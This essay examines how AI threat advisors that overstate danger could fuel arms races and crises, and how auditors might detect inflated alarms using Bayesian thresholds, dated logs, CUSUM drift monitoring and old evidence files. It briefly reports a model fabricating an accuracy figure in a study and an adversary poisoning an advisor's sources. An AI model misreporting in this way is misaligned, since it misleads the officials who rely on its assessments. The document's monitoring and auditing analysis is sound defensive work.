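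The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. In them, a state builds more arms in response to its rival's arms and to grievances that would remain even if the rival disarmed, while the cost of its own arms slows the buildup. When these pressures balance, its arsenal stops growing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side settles at 0.8 times the other's level plus 2:

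*x* = 0.8*y* + 2

*y* = 0.8*x* + 2

Both equations hold when each side has 10, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10.

Now suppose an AI advisor leads the first side to believe its rival's arms are 20 percent larger than they are. The first side responds to 1.2*y*, so its equation becomes *x* = 0.96*y* + 2. The rival still sees the first side's arms accurately, so its equation stays the same. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 0.768*x* + 3.92, so the first side settles at about 16.9 and its rival at about 15.5.

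| Overstatement by one side's advisor | First side's arms | Rival's arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| 20% | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| 40% | 40.8 | 34.6 |
| 50% | 110 | 90 |
| 60% | No stable level | No stable level |

The damage grows much faster than the error. Arms levels can stabilize only if the product of the two sides' response rates is less than 1. Without an error, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but an overstatement of about 56 percent raises it to 1. Beyond that point, whenever the first side adds arms, its rival adds arms too, and the first side then responds with a larger increase than its last.

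If both governments use advisors that overstate by 20 percent, each side settles at 50, and the limit falls from 56 to 25 percent. This could easily happen if the two governments' AI systems make similar mistakes, as different companies' models often do.

A single false alarm does much less harm in this example than a lasting bias. If the first side overstates the threat once and then assesses it accurately, it builds up to 11.6, its rival responds with 11.3, and each later response is smaller until both are back at 10. An auditor should therefore worry more about a modest error in every monthly assessment than about a larger one that is corrected within days, provided that no fighting starts before the correction.

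Real governments don't respond at fixed rates, and they run out of money long before their arms reach 110. Richardson said his equations described what "people would do if they did not stop to think". Jervis took up that remark, according to *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (Poast, 2021). Leaders who rely on an AI advisor to interpret every move may stop to think less often.

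### When talk alone can start a conflict

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) examines whether a troublemaker could push two states into conflict just by talking.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing what the other will do. Being hawkish has a cost *c*, which varies between leaders and which each keeps private. A leader who is hawkish against a dove gains *µ*, and one who is dovish against a hawk loses *d*. If the rival will be hawkish with probability *p*, the advantage of choosing the hawkish action is

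*µ* − *c* + (*d* − *µ*) × *p*

The result depends on which is larger, *d* or *µ*. In an invented example, a leader's cost *c* is 5, and something raises the leader's estimate of *p* from 30 to 80 percent:

| | Advantage of being hawkish at 30% | At 80% | Effect of the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being caught out is the main worry (*d* = 8, *µ* = 2) | −1.2 | +1.8 | Dove becomes hawk |
| Taking advantage is the main attraction (*d* = 2, *µ* = 8) | +1.2 | −1.8 | Hawk becomes dove |

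Economists call the first case strategic complements, because aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other. The second is strategic substitutes, where it makes the other side back down. Baliga and Sjöström link strategic complements to the fear before the First World War and strategic substitutes to the failure to deter Hitler.

They then add a hard-liner who knows how hawkish the leader of one country is and can make public statements. Everyone knows that the hard-liner wants this leader to be aggressive, but with strategic complements the statements can still work. The hard-liner makes a provocative statement only when the leader is a moderate who would turn hawkish out of fear. The rival leader therefore expects the moderate to turn hawkish, and turns hawkish too unless firmly committed to peace. Expecting that response, the moderate has good reason to turn hawkish, as the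 hard-liner wanted. Both leaders end up worse off than they would be without the hard-liner.

Even the hard-liner's silence does harm, because the rival takes it as a sign that the leader is not one of these moderates. Some of them would have kept the peace if there were no hard-liner, so the silence makes the rival warier than it would have been without one.

With strategic substitutes, the hard-liner can do nothing, because any statement that made the rival more aggressive would make the hard-liner's own leader back down. The hard-liner also has no power if the rival is very likely to yield to aggression.

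It is often unclear which case applies, and the two sides of a conflict may respond differently. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

### An advisor that only one side can hear

Baliga and Sjöström point out that private messages would be useless to their hard-liner, who influences one leader by publicly provoking the other. The hard-liner also has nothing new to tell that leader, who already knows his own preferences. An AI advisor's messages are private, but it can claim to know what the rival is planning, which the leader does not know. If the advisor says that *p* is 80 percent and the leader believes it, the leader in the first row of the table turns hawkish even though the rival has heard nothing.

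The distinction between complements and substitutes still applies to such an advisor, because it determines what a frightened leader does. In the second row, manufactured alarm leads to a concession instead of a confrontation, which could suit an adversary who has poisoned the advisor's sources.

The assumption that everyone knows the messenger's motives does not apply here, because a leader who knew that the advisor always reported 80 percent would learn nothing from hearing it again. Manufactured alarm delivered in private works only while the leader trusts the advisor more than it deserves. If the warning leaks to the press, the rival hears it too, and the situation becomes more like the hard-liner case.

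Knowing about a bias may not be enough to protect people from it. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017), a third party with private information sent a public message to two players in a laboratory conflict game. A hawkish message made hawkish play more likely, and the third party's incentives made little difference to how the players responded. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that the message gave both players an obvious point on which to coordinate their expectations. Laboratory players may be more suggestible than national leaders, who have staff and more at stake. But an agency probably shouldn't expect the label "this system may overstate threats" to solve the problem.

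### Can peaceful states reassure each other?

If both sides want only security, they might be able to stop a spiral by showing each other that this is all they want. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models how an arms build-up can reasonably make a rival more suspicious even if nobody is biased. He looks for conditions in which a security-seeking state can hold back to reduce that suspicion.

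In an invented example, 50 of 100 states want to expand and 50 want only security. Of the expansionist states, 45 build up their arms, and 20 of the security-seeking states do the same out of fear. An observer who sees a build-up should think there is a 69 percent chance that the state is expansionist (45 of 65). If a state holds back, the chance is only 14 percent (5 of 35). Restraint is therefore informative, as costly signals generally are, because few expansionist states are willing to hold back.

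Charles Glaser, another political scientist, is also fairly optimistic about reassurance. He and others argue that a state unsure of its rival's motives may often run less risk by trying to cooperate than by starting a spiral of hostility with a rival that might be peaceful.

Manufactured alarm weakens this defence. If AI advisors frighten 40 of the 50 security-seeking states into building, instead of 20, a build-up means only a 53 percent chance of expansionist aims (45 of 85). A rival who doesn't know about the false warnings will still infer 69 percent and be more frightened than the evidence warrants. An advisor could also dismiss a rival's genuine restraint as a trick.

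Leaders can misjudge a rival's opportunities as well as its motives. Acharya and Ramsay model a security dilemma in which each state has imprecise information about how much it would gain by defecting while the other cooperated. An AI advisor could therefore create fear by overstating the advantage of a surprise attack, even if it described the rival's wishes accurately. Assurances of peaceful intent would do little to correct that error.

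### How often do spirals cause wars?

The evidence that spirals cause wars by themselves is limited. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, says that we cannot draw definitive conclusions about how misperception affects war, and that leaders have gone to war after overestimating hostility and after underestimating it. Historians study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how often governments misread each other without fighting. A rival's intentions may also remain uncertain even after all the archives are open. Jervis thought it was still unclear, more than 70 years later, whether the British had judged Germany correctly before 1914.

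The Cold War is the most famous possible case of a false alarm creating a real danger. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis says that he has given different answers over the years to whether it came from each side's search for security. Repeated war scares also passed without a war between the superpowers, which suggests that mutual fear is often not enough to cause one.

A false alarm can also be dangerous without a long spiral. If leaders believe that war is inevitable, Jervis writes, they may see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, cites Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as a war that began because one side feared the other would strike first. One alarming report at the wrong moment could be enough to start such a war, and a later correction would then be useless.

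### When the evidence catches up with the alarm

Adding a feedback term to the opening equation shows what the adversary's reaction does to an audit. Let *f* be the share of any rise in alarm that comes back a month later as real tension, because officials acted on it and the adversary responded. Then

tension = outside tension + *f* × (last month's alarm − usual alarm)

and the opening equation becomes

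alarm = outside tension + *f* × (last month's alarm − usual alarm) + inflation + noise

Outside tension is the part that has nothing to do with the advisor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it stays at 40, the usual alarm is also 40, and *f* is 0.5. In month 1 a new version of the advisor begins to overstate by 20 points. Ignoring noise:

| Month | Inflation | Alarm | Tension, as a clean indicator would show it |
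|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| 4 | 20 | 77.5 | 57.5 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The first warning, of 60, is false when the advisor gives it. Tension then climbs towards 60, and an auditor who compares that warning with later evidence will credit the advisor with being right early. An advisor with good secret intelligence would produce the same pattern, with alarm rising before the public indicators.

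Comparing the alarm with a clean indicator from the same month still correctly shows that the alarm is inflated by 20 points. But the auditor would attribute the other 20 points of the rise to outside events, although the advisor's error caused them too. The danger is real either way, because the adversary's missiles are just as ready to fire when a software error provoked their deployment.

The value of *f* depends on what officials do. It is zero if they ignore the warning, and if it reached 1, tension would have no stable level, as in Richardson's race. It can also be negative. If *f* is −0.5 because the adversary backs down when challenged, tension falls to 30 in month 2 and settles at about 33. The falling indicator would make the advisor's warning look foolish. A warranted warning would look just as foolish if it led officials to deter a real attack and the indicator then fell, so an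 auditor could wrongly discount a warning because it had worked.

### What a dated log can show

The order of events offers some help. An auditor could keep a log of the government's own alerts, exercises and public statements, with the adversary's moves beside them. Here is an invented example:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The AI advisor's alarm rises from 40 to 60 |
| 6 March | The government sends two warships to a disputed strait |
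| 9 March | The rival cancels leave at its nearest naval base |
| 15 March | The rival begins a naval exercise |

This sequence suggests that the rival was reacting to the warships. The case is stronger if the rival's measures are confined to the strait and end soon after the ships leave. But if the auditor learns that the rival ordered fuel for the exercise on 20 February, the exercise can't have been a response to the ships, though the cancelled leave still might have been. A large exercise takes weeks or months to plan, so the auditor should try to date each decision as well as the visible action.

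The most useful entries are preparations the adversary began before the government did anything the adversary could have noticed. They are evidence that at least part of the danger came from outside. If the auditor looks hard for such preparations and finds none, manufactured alarm becomes more likely.

A single alert followed by a rival's move proves little, because rivals make moves often anyway. If a rival makes an average of two notable moves a month at random, the chance that at least one will fall within ten days after any given alert is about 49 percent. An auditor therefore needs many alerts. If the rival made a move within ten days after 10 of 12 widely spaced alerts, chance alone would produce a count that high or higher less than 2 percent of the time. Even then, both governments might have been responding to the same outside event, or holding their exercises in the same season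 every year.

Anticipation is a harder problem because it can make the order of events a misleading guide to cause. A government may raise its readiness because it correctly expects an attack, so its alert will appear in the log before the adversary's move even though it didn't cause that move. The adversary may also react early, if it has learned of an exercise from a spy or a published schedule. Its response will then appear in the log before the exercise that provoked it.

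Because of secrecy, the auditor may never learn of the adversary's covert preparations and may lack clearance to know about the government's own. Baliga and Sjöström recount Daniel Ellsberg's description of US naval patrols ordered into the Gulf of Tonkin in January 1965 "with the mission of provoking an attack". An auditor whose log left out those orders would have seen any North Vietnamese response as unprovoked. American analysts had a similar gap when they assessed the Soviet war scare without comparing Soviet activity with secret American operations. The auditor therefore needs access to information about the government's secret operations, which agencies will be reluctant to grant.

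Commanders could make the log more informative by choosing the dates of some routine exercises at random and keeping them secret until shortly beforehand. If the adversary's activity regularly rose after those dates, anticipation and the season would be poor explanations. This would measure only the response to routine exercises, and the adversary might react quite differently to an alert during a crisis.

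### Who caused the danger, and what to do about it

Suppose an auditor concludes from the log that the AI advisor's false warning started a confrontation. Officials should correct the advisor, but they can't treat the danger as imaginary, because the rival's forces are now on alert.

In the feedback example, correcting the advisor after tension has reached 60 would bring the alarm down to 60 at once. Tension would then fall to 50 a month later, 45 the month after, and so on towards 40. Real fear may last longer, because the rival has watched a build-up that it could reasonably take as a sign of aggression and has no way of knowing that a faulty AI system caused it. If the government explained this, the rival might not believe it.

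The cause can still help officials choose a response. If the rival began preparing only after the government's own deployments, it is more likely to be frightened, and reassurance is more likely to work. If it was already preparing for an attack, concessions are riskier. The timing is only a clue, since an expansionist state may also welcome a provocation as an excuse.

Reassurance can be direct. When Nikita Khrushchev indicated in 1962 that he was willing to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also told President Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis cites this as an attempt to remove any reason for the Americans to strike first.

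Jervis also recommends dividing a large exchange into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. A government that has sent two warships to the strait could withdraw one and see whether the rival restores leave at its base. If the rival sends reinforcements instead, the government has given up one ship's presence for a few days and learned something about the rival's intentions that it could not have learned from the log.

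## How strong must the evidence be before an alarm is called inflated?

An auditor will rarely have proof that an AI advisor manufactured an alarm. More often, the auditor will find a gap between the alarm and the baseline, a doubtful source or two, and a log with more than one plausible explanation. The auditor still has to decide whether to tell officials to discount the warning. The evidence needed depends on how common manufactured alarm is, and on how much harm would come from discounting a real warning or trusting a manufactured one.

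### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *m* be the probability that the alarm is manufactured, *W* the cost of a wrongful discount (rejecting a warranted warning) and *M* the cost of missed inflation (passing a manufactured one). Discounting the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *m*) × *W*, and passing it has an expected cost of *m* × *M*. Discounting is therefore the better choice when

*m* / (1 − *m*) > *W* / *M*

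The left side is the odds that the alarm is manufactured. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before the audit multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the alarm is manufactured than if it is warranted. Rearranging gives a rule for the evidence. Discount the alarm only if

likelihood ratio > (probability warranted / probability manufactured) × (*W* / *M*)

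where both probabilities are the ones the auditor held before seeing the evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor starts with a 10 percent chance that the alarm is manufactured and thinks discounting a real alarm would do 5 times as much harm as missing a manufactured one. Before calling the alarm inflated, the auditor needs evidence that is at least (0.9 / 0.1) × 5 = 45 times as likely if the alarm is manufactured as if it is real. An auditor with just that much evidence would be about 83 percent sure the alarm was manufactured.

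A ratio of 45 is hard to get from indicators. In the opening example, the alarm rose by 20 points more than the indicator did, with a typical error of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of 20 is about 7.4 times as likely when the advisor has added 20 points as when it has added nothing. An auditor who started with a 10 percent probability that the alarm was inflated would raise it to only about 45 percent.

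A second clean indicator showing the same gap would raise the ratio only to about 14, because any error in the alarm itself would affect both comparisons. On these assumptions, raising the ratio to 45 would take about 20 clean indicators with unrelated errors.

Even a ratio of 7.4 is too high, because it assumes that warranted warnings never go beyond the public evidence. If one in four warranted warnings rests on secret intelligence and so also produces a gap of about 20, the ratio drops to 2.8.

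Direct evidence about a source can be much stronger. Suppose investigators find that a key report the advisor cited does not exist. If that happens with half of manufactured alarms and 1 percent of warranted ones, the likelihood ratio is 50, and this discovery is stronger evidence than all 20 indicators together.

### Why half of an audit's flags can be wrong

Even if an audit is right most of the time, about half of the alarms it flags as manufactured can still be warranted. Suppose that 5 percent of alarms are manufactured, and that an audit flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Of 2,000 alarms, 100 are manufactured, and the audit flags 90 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 warranted ones. Of the 185 alarms flagged, 51 percent are warranted.

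The rule also shows that a flag from this audit does not quite justify a discount, even if both mistakes are equally bad. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, while the starting odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a warranted warning. If a wrongful discount is 5 times as bad as the other mistake, the ratio must be 95 to justify a discount. With the same 90% catch rate, an audit would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 warranted warnings to reach that ratio.

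The same audit is much more reliable when it clears an alarm than when it flags one. It clears 1,815 of the 2,000 alarms, and only 10 of those, or about 0.6 percent, are manufactured.

Repeating the audit would help a great deal if the two audits made unrelated mistakes, because two flags would then have a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324. But both auditors could misjudge a warning based on secret intelligence for the same reason. If the second audit also flags half of the warranted warnings that the first one wrongly flagged, its flag has a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the combined ratio is about 32.

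No agency seems to have published the true share of manufactured alarms, so the 5 and 10 percent in these examples are guesses. An auditor can reasonably choose a higher starting figure for the month after the advisor's model changes than for a month when nothing about the advisor has changed. But an auditor who already suspects the advisor and chooses the figure after seeing the gap will count the same evidence twice.

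### Which mistake costs more?

The required ratio moves a long way with the costs:

| Starting probability of manufacture | Missed inflation costs 5 times as much | Equal costs | Wrongful discount costs 5 times as much | Wrongful discount costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 49 | 245 | 980 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 9 | 45 | 180 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

A figure below 1 means that the auditor should discount the alarm unless the evidence favours it.

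The usual argument is that a missed warning is worse than a false alarm. A surprise attack can destroy forces before they disperse, but a government that puts its troops on alert for nothing can stand them down.

Research on natural hazards offers some support for this. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested what would have happened if authorities at several volcanoes had acted on machine-learning forecasts. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. A miss therefore costs $4 million on average, or 8 times as much as a false alarm. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the forecasts would have meant 40 false alarms but still cut losses by about 90 percent, if people had evacuated in time.

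But putting missiles on alert can make a war more likely, whereas closing a hiking trail does not make a volcano more likely to erupt. In the worst case, a government strikes first against an attack that was never coming. A state whose missile submarines would survive an attack also loses less by waiting, because it can still retaliate. Exaggeration that goes unnoticed also tends to recur, since an advisor that nobody corrects may overstate the danger again.

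With nuclear weapons, wrongly discounting a real warning and missing an inflated one could both end in catastrophe, but their expected harms can differ because one mistake may raise the chance of catastrophe more than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would be equally terrible however it began, that a wrongful discount raises its probability by 1 percentage point, and that missed inflation raises it by 2. The expected harm of a wrongful discount is then half that of missed inflation, so an auditor who starts with a 10 percent probability that the alarm is inflated needs a likelihood ratio of only 4.5 to call it inflated.

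If the state's forces could not survive a first attack, ignoring a real warning might raise the probability by 10 points instead. If failing to recognize an inflated alarm still raised it by 2 points, the required ratio would be back at 45. But leaders with vulnerable forces are also the most tempted to strike early, so that mistake might raise the probability by 10 points too, reducing the required ratio to 9. Vulnerability makes both mistakes worse, and it's unclear which it worsens more.

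### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

A false alarm can also do harm later, if people who have heard too many stop responding. The best-known evidence comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turned out to be false. From 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

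When tornado forecasters adopted a higher threshold for issuing warnings, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time had effects of about equal size on casualties, so improving one by worsening the other would probably not save lives.

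Their study measured casualties but not how people responded to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done soon after severe storms. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual rate of false alarms did not predict how common people thought they were, and nearly two thirds of respondents believed there were few or none in their area. People may learn from experience without being able to report it, or these counties may differ in some other way. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

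A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect in a survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87 percent and did not predict whether they had taken shelter or other precautions. Respondents put the ratio at 39 percent, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Respondents reported their own behavior, so they may have overstated their precautions.

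Evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that people can become less responsive to repeated warnings even when the warnings are good. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how people reacted to more than 3,000 alerts. In its data, people moved quickly to shelter at first, but their response faded, and the quality of the alerts could not explain the decline. If people had stayed as responsive as they were at first, another 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later periods could have been prevented.

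Officials read warnings every week and have staff who remember the last one, so they may be quicker to notice a poor record than residents listening for a siren. They may also understand better what a warning was based on. In a review of the wider research, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, say that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning.

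Lost trust in warnings could greatly reduce the strength of evidence the auditor's rule requires. In an invented example, ignoring a warranted warning does 100 units of harm and passing a manufactured one does 20, which gives the ratio of 5 used earlier. If each manufactured warning also makes officials 2 percentage points less likely to act on each of the next ten warranted ones, the lost trust adds 10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20 units of harm. This doubles the harm from missed inflation, so the ratio the evidence must reach falls from 45 to about 23.

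A false warning makes officials trust its source less only if they find out that it was false. If the adversary reacts to the alarm and real danger follows, the warning may increase officials' trust. Officials can also lose trust in an auditor, and probably would if half of the auditor's flags turned out to be wrong.

### Watching for drift month by month

A single comparison is often too weak to act on, but an auditor can add up small gaps over many months. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies a version of it to groups of AI agents. For an AI advisor, the auditor would calculate each month

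*S* = max(0, last month's *S* + gap − usual gap − *k*)

and flag the advisor when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance, *k*, is an amount the auditor subtracts every month so that ordinary variation does not build up. A common choice is half the overstatement that the auditor wants to detect.

Suppose the usual gap is zero and the threshold is 40. The auditor wants to detect an overstatement of 10 points, so *k* is 5. If the monthly gaps are 12, 3, 15, 9, 14 and 18 points, *S* goes to 7, 5, 15, 19, 28 and 41, and the auditor flags the advisor in the sixth month. No single gap would be very remarkable if gaps typically vary by 10 points.

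The choice of threshold is a trade between false flags and delay. These are approximate averages for the same invented advisor, if its gaps follow a bell curve and one month's gap does not affect the next:

| Threshold *h* | Time to a false flag | Delay in detecting a 10-point overstatement | Delay in detecting a 3-point overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 years | 6 months | 33 months |
| 40 | 28 years | 8 months | 5 years |
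| 50 | 78 years | 10 months | 9 years |

Raising the threshold by 10 points adds about two months to the delay in flagging a 10-point overstatement and makes false flags nearly three times rarer. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) gives the general result for a textbook CUSUM: the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. The delay still matters, because an advisor that overstates the danger for ten months can do a lot of harm. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests CUSUM on clinical risk models, makes a similar point about a threshold that produced no false alarms, under which a degraded model would go on scoring patients until somebody noticed.

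The test's main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that it is slow to catch a small overstatement. An overstatement of 3 points adds 3 to the sum each month on average, but the allowance subtracts 5. The sum keeps falling back to zero and crosses the threshold only by chance, after an average of 5 years, by which time the agency may have replaced the advisor. Lowering the allowance to 1.5 and leaving the threshold at 40 would cut the average delay to about 17 months, but false flags would come about every 4 years instead of every 28. A small steady bias is still worth catching because of the damage it does in Richardson's arms race model.

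CUSUM is closely related to the likelihood-ratio rule. With these numbers, *S* divided by 10 is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 45 corresponds to a sum of about 38. But the sum resets to zero whenever the evidence points the other way, so the auditor in effect chooses the starting month that makes the case look strongest. A sum of 38 is therefore weaker evidence than a ratio of 45 from one comparison planned in advance.

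The test can also flag a justified warning based on secret intelligence, because the sum keeps rising as long as the alarm is stronger than the public evidence supports.

Tests on language models give some reason for caution. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes monitors for detecting declines in a model's performance during a long conversation. The researchers tuned a CUSUM rule on one model and applied it unchanged to two others, where it detected 6 of 18 and 1 of 18 declining conversations within 33 turns. In ordinary conversations the decline began at the first turn, so the monitor's baseline already included it. An auditor whose reference year already contains inflation has the same problem, and one who keeps the old settings after a change of model may miss most of the drift.

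Better evidence can shorten the delay without adding false flags. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM with a learned statistic detected made-up output from a language model 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) after it began, counting only the cases it caught. A simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate took 31 tokens. Improving the baseline may therefore help an auditor more than adjusting the threshold.

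### Can an AI system decide when to ask a human?

Agencies that produce thousands of AI-assisted reports will be tempted to have another AI system screen them and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. That system would need its own threshold for when to pass a report on. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight language models decide whether to escalate, meaning to pass a decision to a human.

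The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or readers judged a comment toxic. Before each prediction, the researchers usually gave the model a hint and told it how accurate the hint was. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

Whether a model should act on its answer or ask a human depends on *R*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer divided by the loss from asking. If the model is right with probability *p* and the loss from asking is set to 1, the average loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *R*, so the model should ask when *p* is below 1 − 1/*R*. If a mistake is 4 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 75 percent.

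When they weren't told how bad a mistake was compared with asking a human, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. By the formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake were about 2 times as bad as asking a human, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad. Two models had estimated thresholds above 100 percent, meaning that the escalation rate fitted to their choices stayed above half even at perfect accuracy.

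A model's confidence was a poor guide to its threshold for escalating a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated most decisions, while GPT-5-mini was slightly underconfident in most conditions and escalated few. An agency that swapped one screening model for another could unintentionally change how many warnings a human checks.

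Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was 4 times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 percent. Training another model to calculate the penalties step by step made its choices almost perfect. But when they removed the hint, this model made up a wrong accuracy figure and did the arithmetic correctly with it.

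That failure matters for threat assessment because nobody can supply a reliable accuracy figure there. The study used yes-or-no tasks with fixed costs, none involving foreign threats. It supports testing a screening model's threshold, but it is weaker evidence of what an agency would find that threshold to be.

### More than one cut-off

The auditor also has a third option, asking a human, which changes the rule. Suppose again that a wrongful discount carries a loss of 100 and missed inflation a loss of 20, and that a proper investigation carries a loss of 5 and would settle the question. Investigating then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of manufacture is between 25 and 95 percent. Passing the alarm has the lowest below that range, and discounting it has the lowest above.

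From a starting probability of 10 percent, those limits correspond to likelihood ratios of 3 and 171. This wide range replaces the single cut-off of 45, and when a ratio falls within it, the auditor should investigate before judging. The ratio of 7.4 from the opening example is in this range, so the gap is a good reason to check the advisor's sources, though it is too weak to justify a discount.

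Investigating becomes less worthwhile as time runs out. If the delay raised the loss from investigating above about 17, it would not be worth doing at any probability, and the auditor would have to choose between passing and discounting. An investigation is also worth less if it might not settle the question.

The cut-off should also depend on what officials want to do with the warning. The costs below are invented, and the starting probability is again 10 percent:

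| Action that rests on the warning | Cost if officials wrongly reject it | Cost if they act on manufactured alarm | Ratio needed to advise against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More surveillance | 20 | 1 | 180 |
| Putting troops on alert | 100 | 20 | 45 |
| Striking first | 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

An auditor should almost never object to more surveillance, which is cheap and may show whether the warning was right. But the auditor should advise against a first strike unless the audit has produced evidence in the warning's favour, because a ratio of 1, which means that the audit found nothing either way, already exceeds the 0.9 threshold for objecting. Officials could therefore reasonably respond to the same assessment by sending more satellites over a border but refusing to attack.

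The auditor should report both the probability and the size of the suspected inflation. In the opening example, there is a 45 percent chance that 20 of the alarm's 70 points are inflation, so the average estimate is about 61. But the estimated danger is 50 under one explanation and 70 under the other, so officials who see only the average may plan for a level that neither explanation supports.

*Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* records a workshop participant's suggestion that public warnings could intensify from green through yellow to red. An auditor could mark threat assessments the same way, but would be tempted to mark every difficult case yellow. A yellow mark is useful only if the auditor also names the check that would settle the matter and the date when the answer is due.

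## Can an AI advisor be tested without an outside estimate of tension?

An auditor can learn a lot about an AI advisor by giving its old and new versions the same evidence. Suppose an agency kept the cables, reports and images behind its advisor's assessment from a year ago. If today's version reads that file and reports more danger than last year's version did, the increase can't be due to a change in the world, because the evidence is the same.

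In the opening example, the alarm rose from 40 to 70. Suppose today's version of the advisor rates last year's file at 55 instead of 40 (55 is also an invented number). About half of the 30-point rise then seems to come from changes in the advisor, and the auditor can find this out without a news index or a bond price.

If today's version rates the old file higher than last year's version did, that doesn't prove today's version exaggerates, because last year's rating may have been too low. To find out which rating was more accurate, the auditor would need experts to assess the file themselves.

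### Two files and one scale

Survey researchers have a similar problem, because people can mean different things by the same answer. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

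The respondents also used the same scale to rate fictional people in short descriptions that King and colleagues call anchoring vignettes. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and suffers in silence because he thinks nobody in the government cares. Moses has the same amount of say whoever rates him, so differences in his ratings show that people use the scale differently. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

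Old evidence files can serve as vignettes for an AI advisor. With one file from a calm period and one from a crisis, the auditor can adapt a simple formula from King and colleagues:

position = (current alarm − rating of calm file) / (rating of crisis file − rating of calm file)

Here are invented ratings for the advisor in the example:

| | Last year's version | Today's version |
|---|---|---|
| Calm file | 20 | 40 |
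| Crisis file | 80 | 85 |
| Alarm about the world at the time | 40 | 70 |
| Position between the two files | 0.33 | 0.67 |

On last year's scale, a position of 0.67 corresponds to 20 + 0.67 × 60, or about 60. The evidence therefore accounts for 20 points of the rise, and the change in the advisor accounts for 10. The auditor who used a single file put the advisor's share at 15, which was too high because this advisor's ratings have risen much more for calm situations than for crises.

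The method assumes that the advisor uses the scale the same way for old and new files, and that both versions interpret an old file as describing the same situation. Either assumption can fail with an AI system.

### How much change is chance?

A model can give different answers to the same file, so the auditor needs to know how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference. With this approach, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models. Kaplan also treats several wordings of one question as a single piece of evidence, so an auditor who gives the advisor 30 old files in six wordings each has 30 independent tests, not 180.

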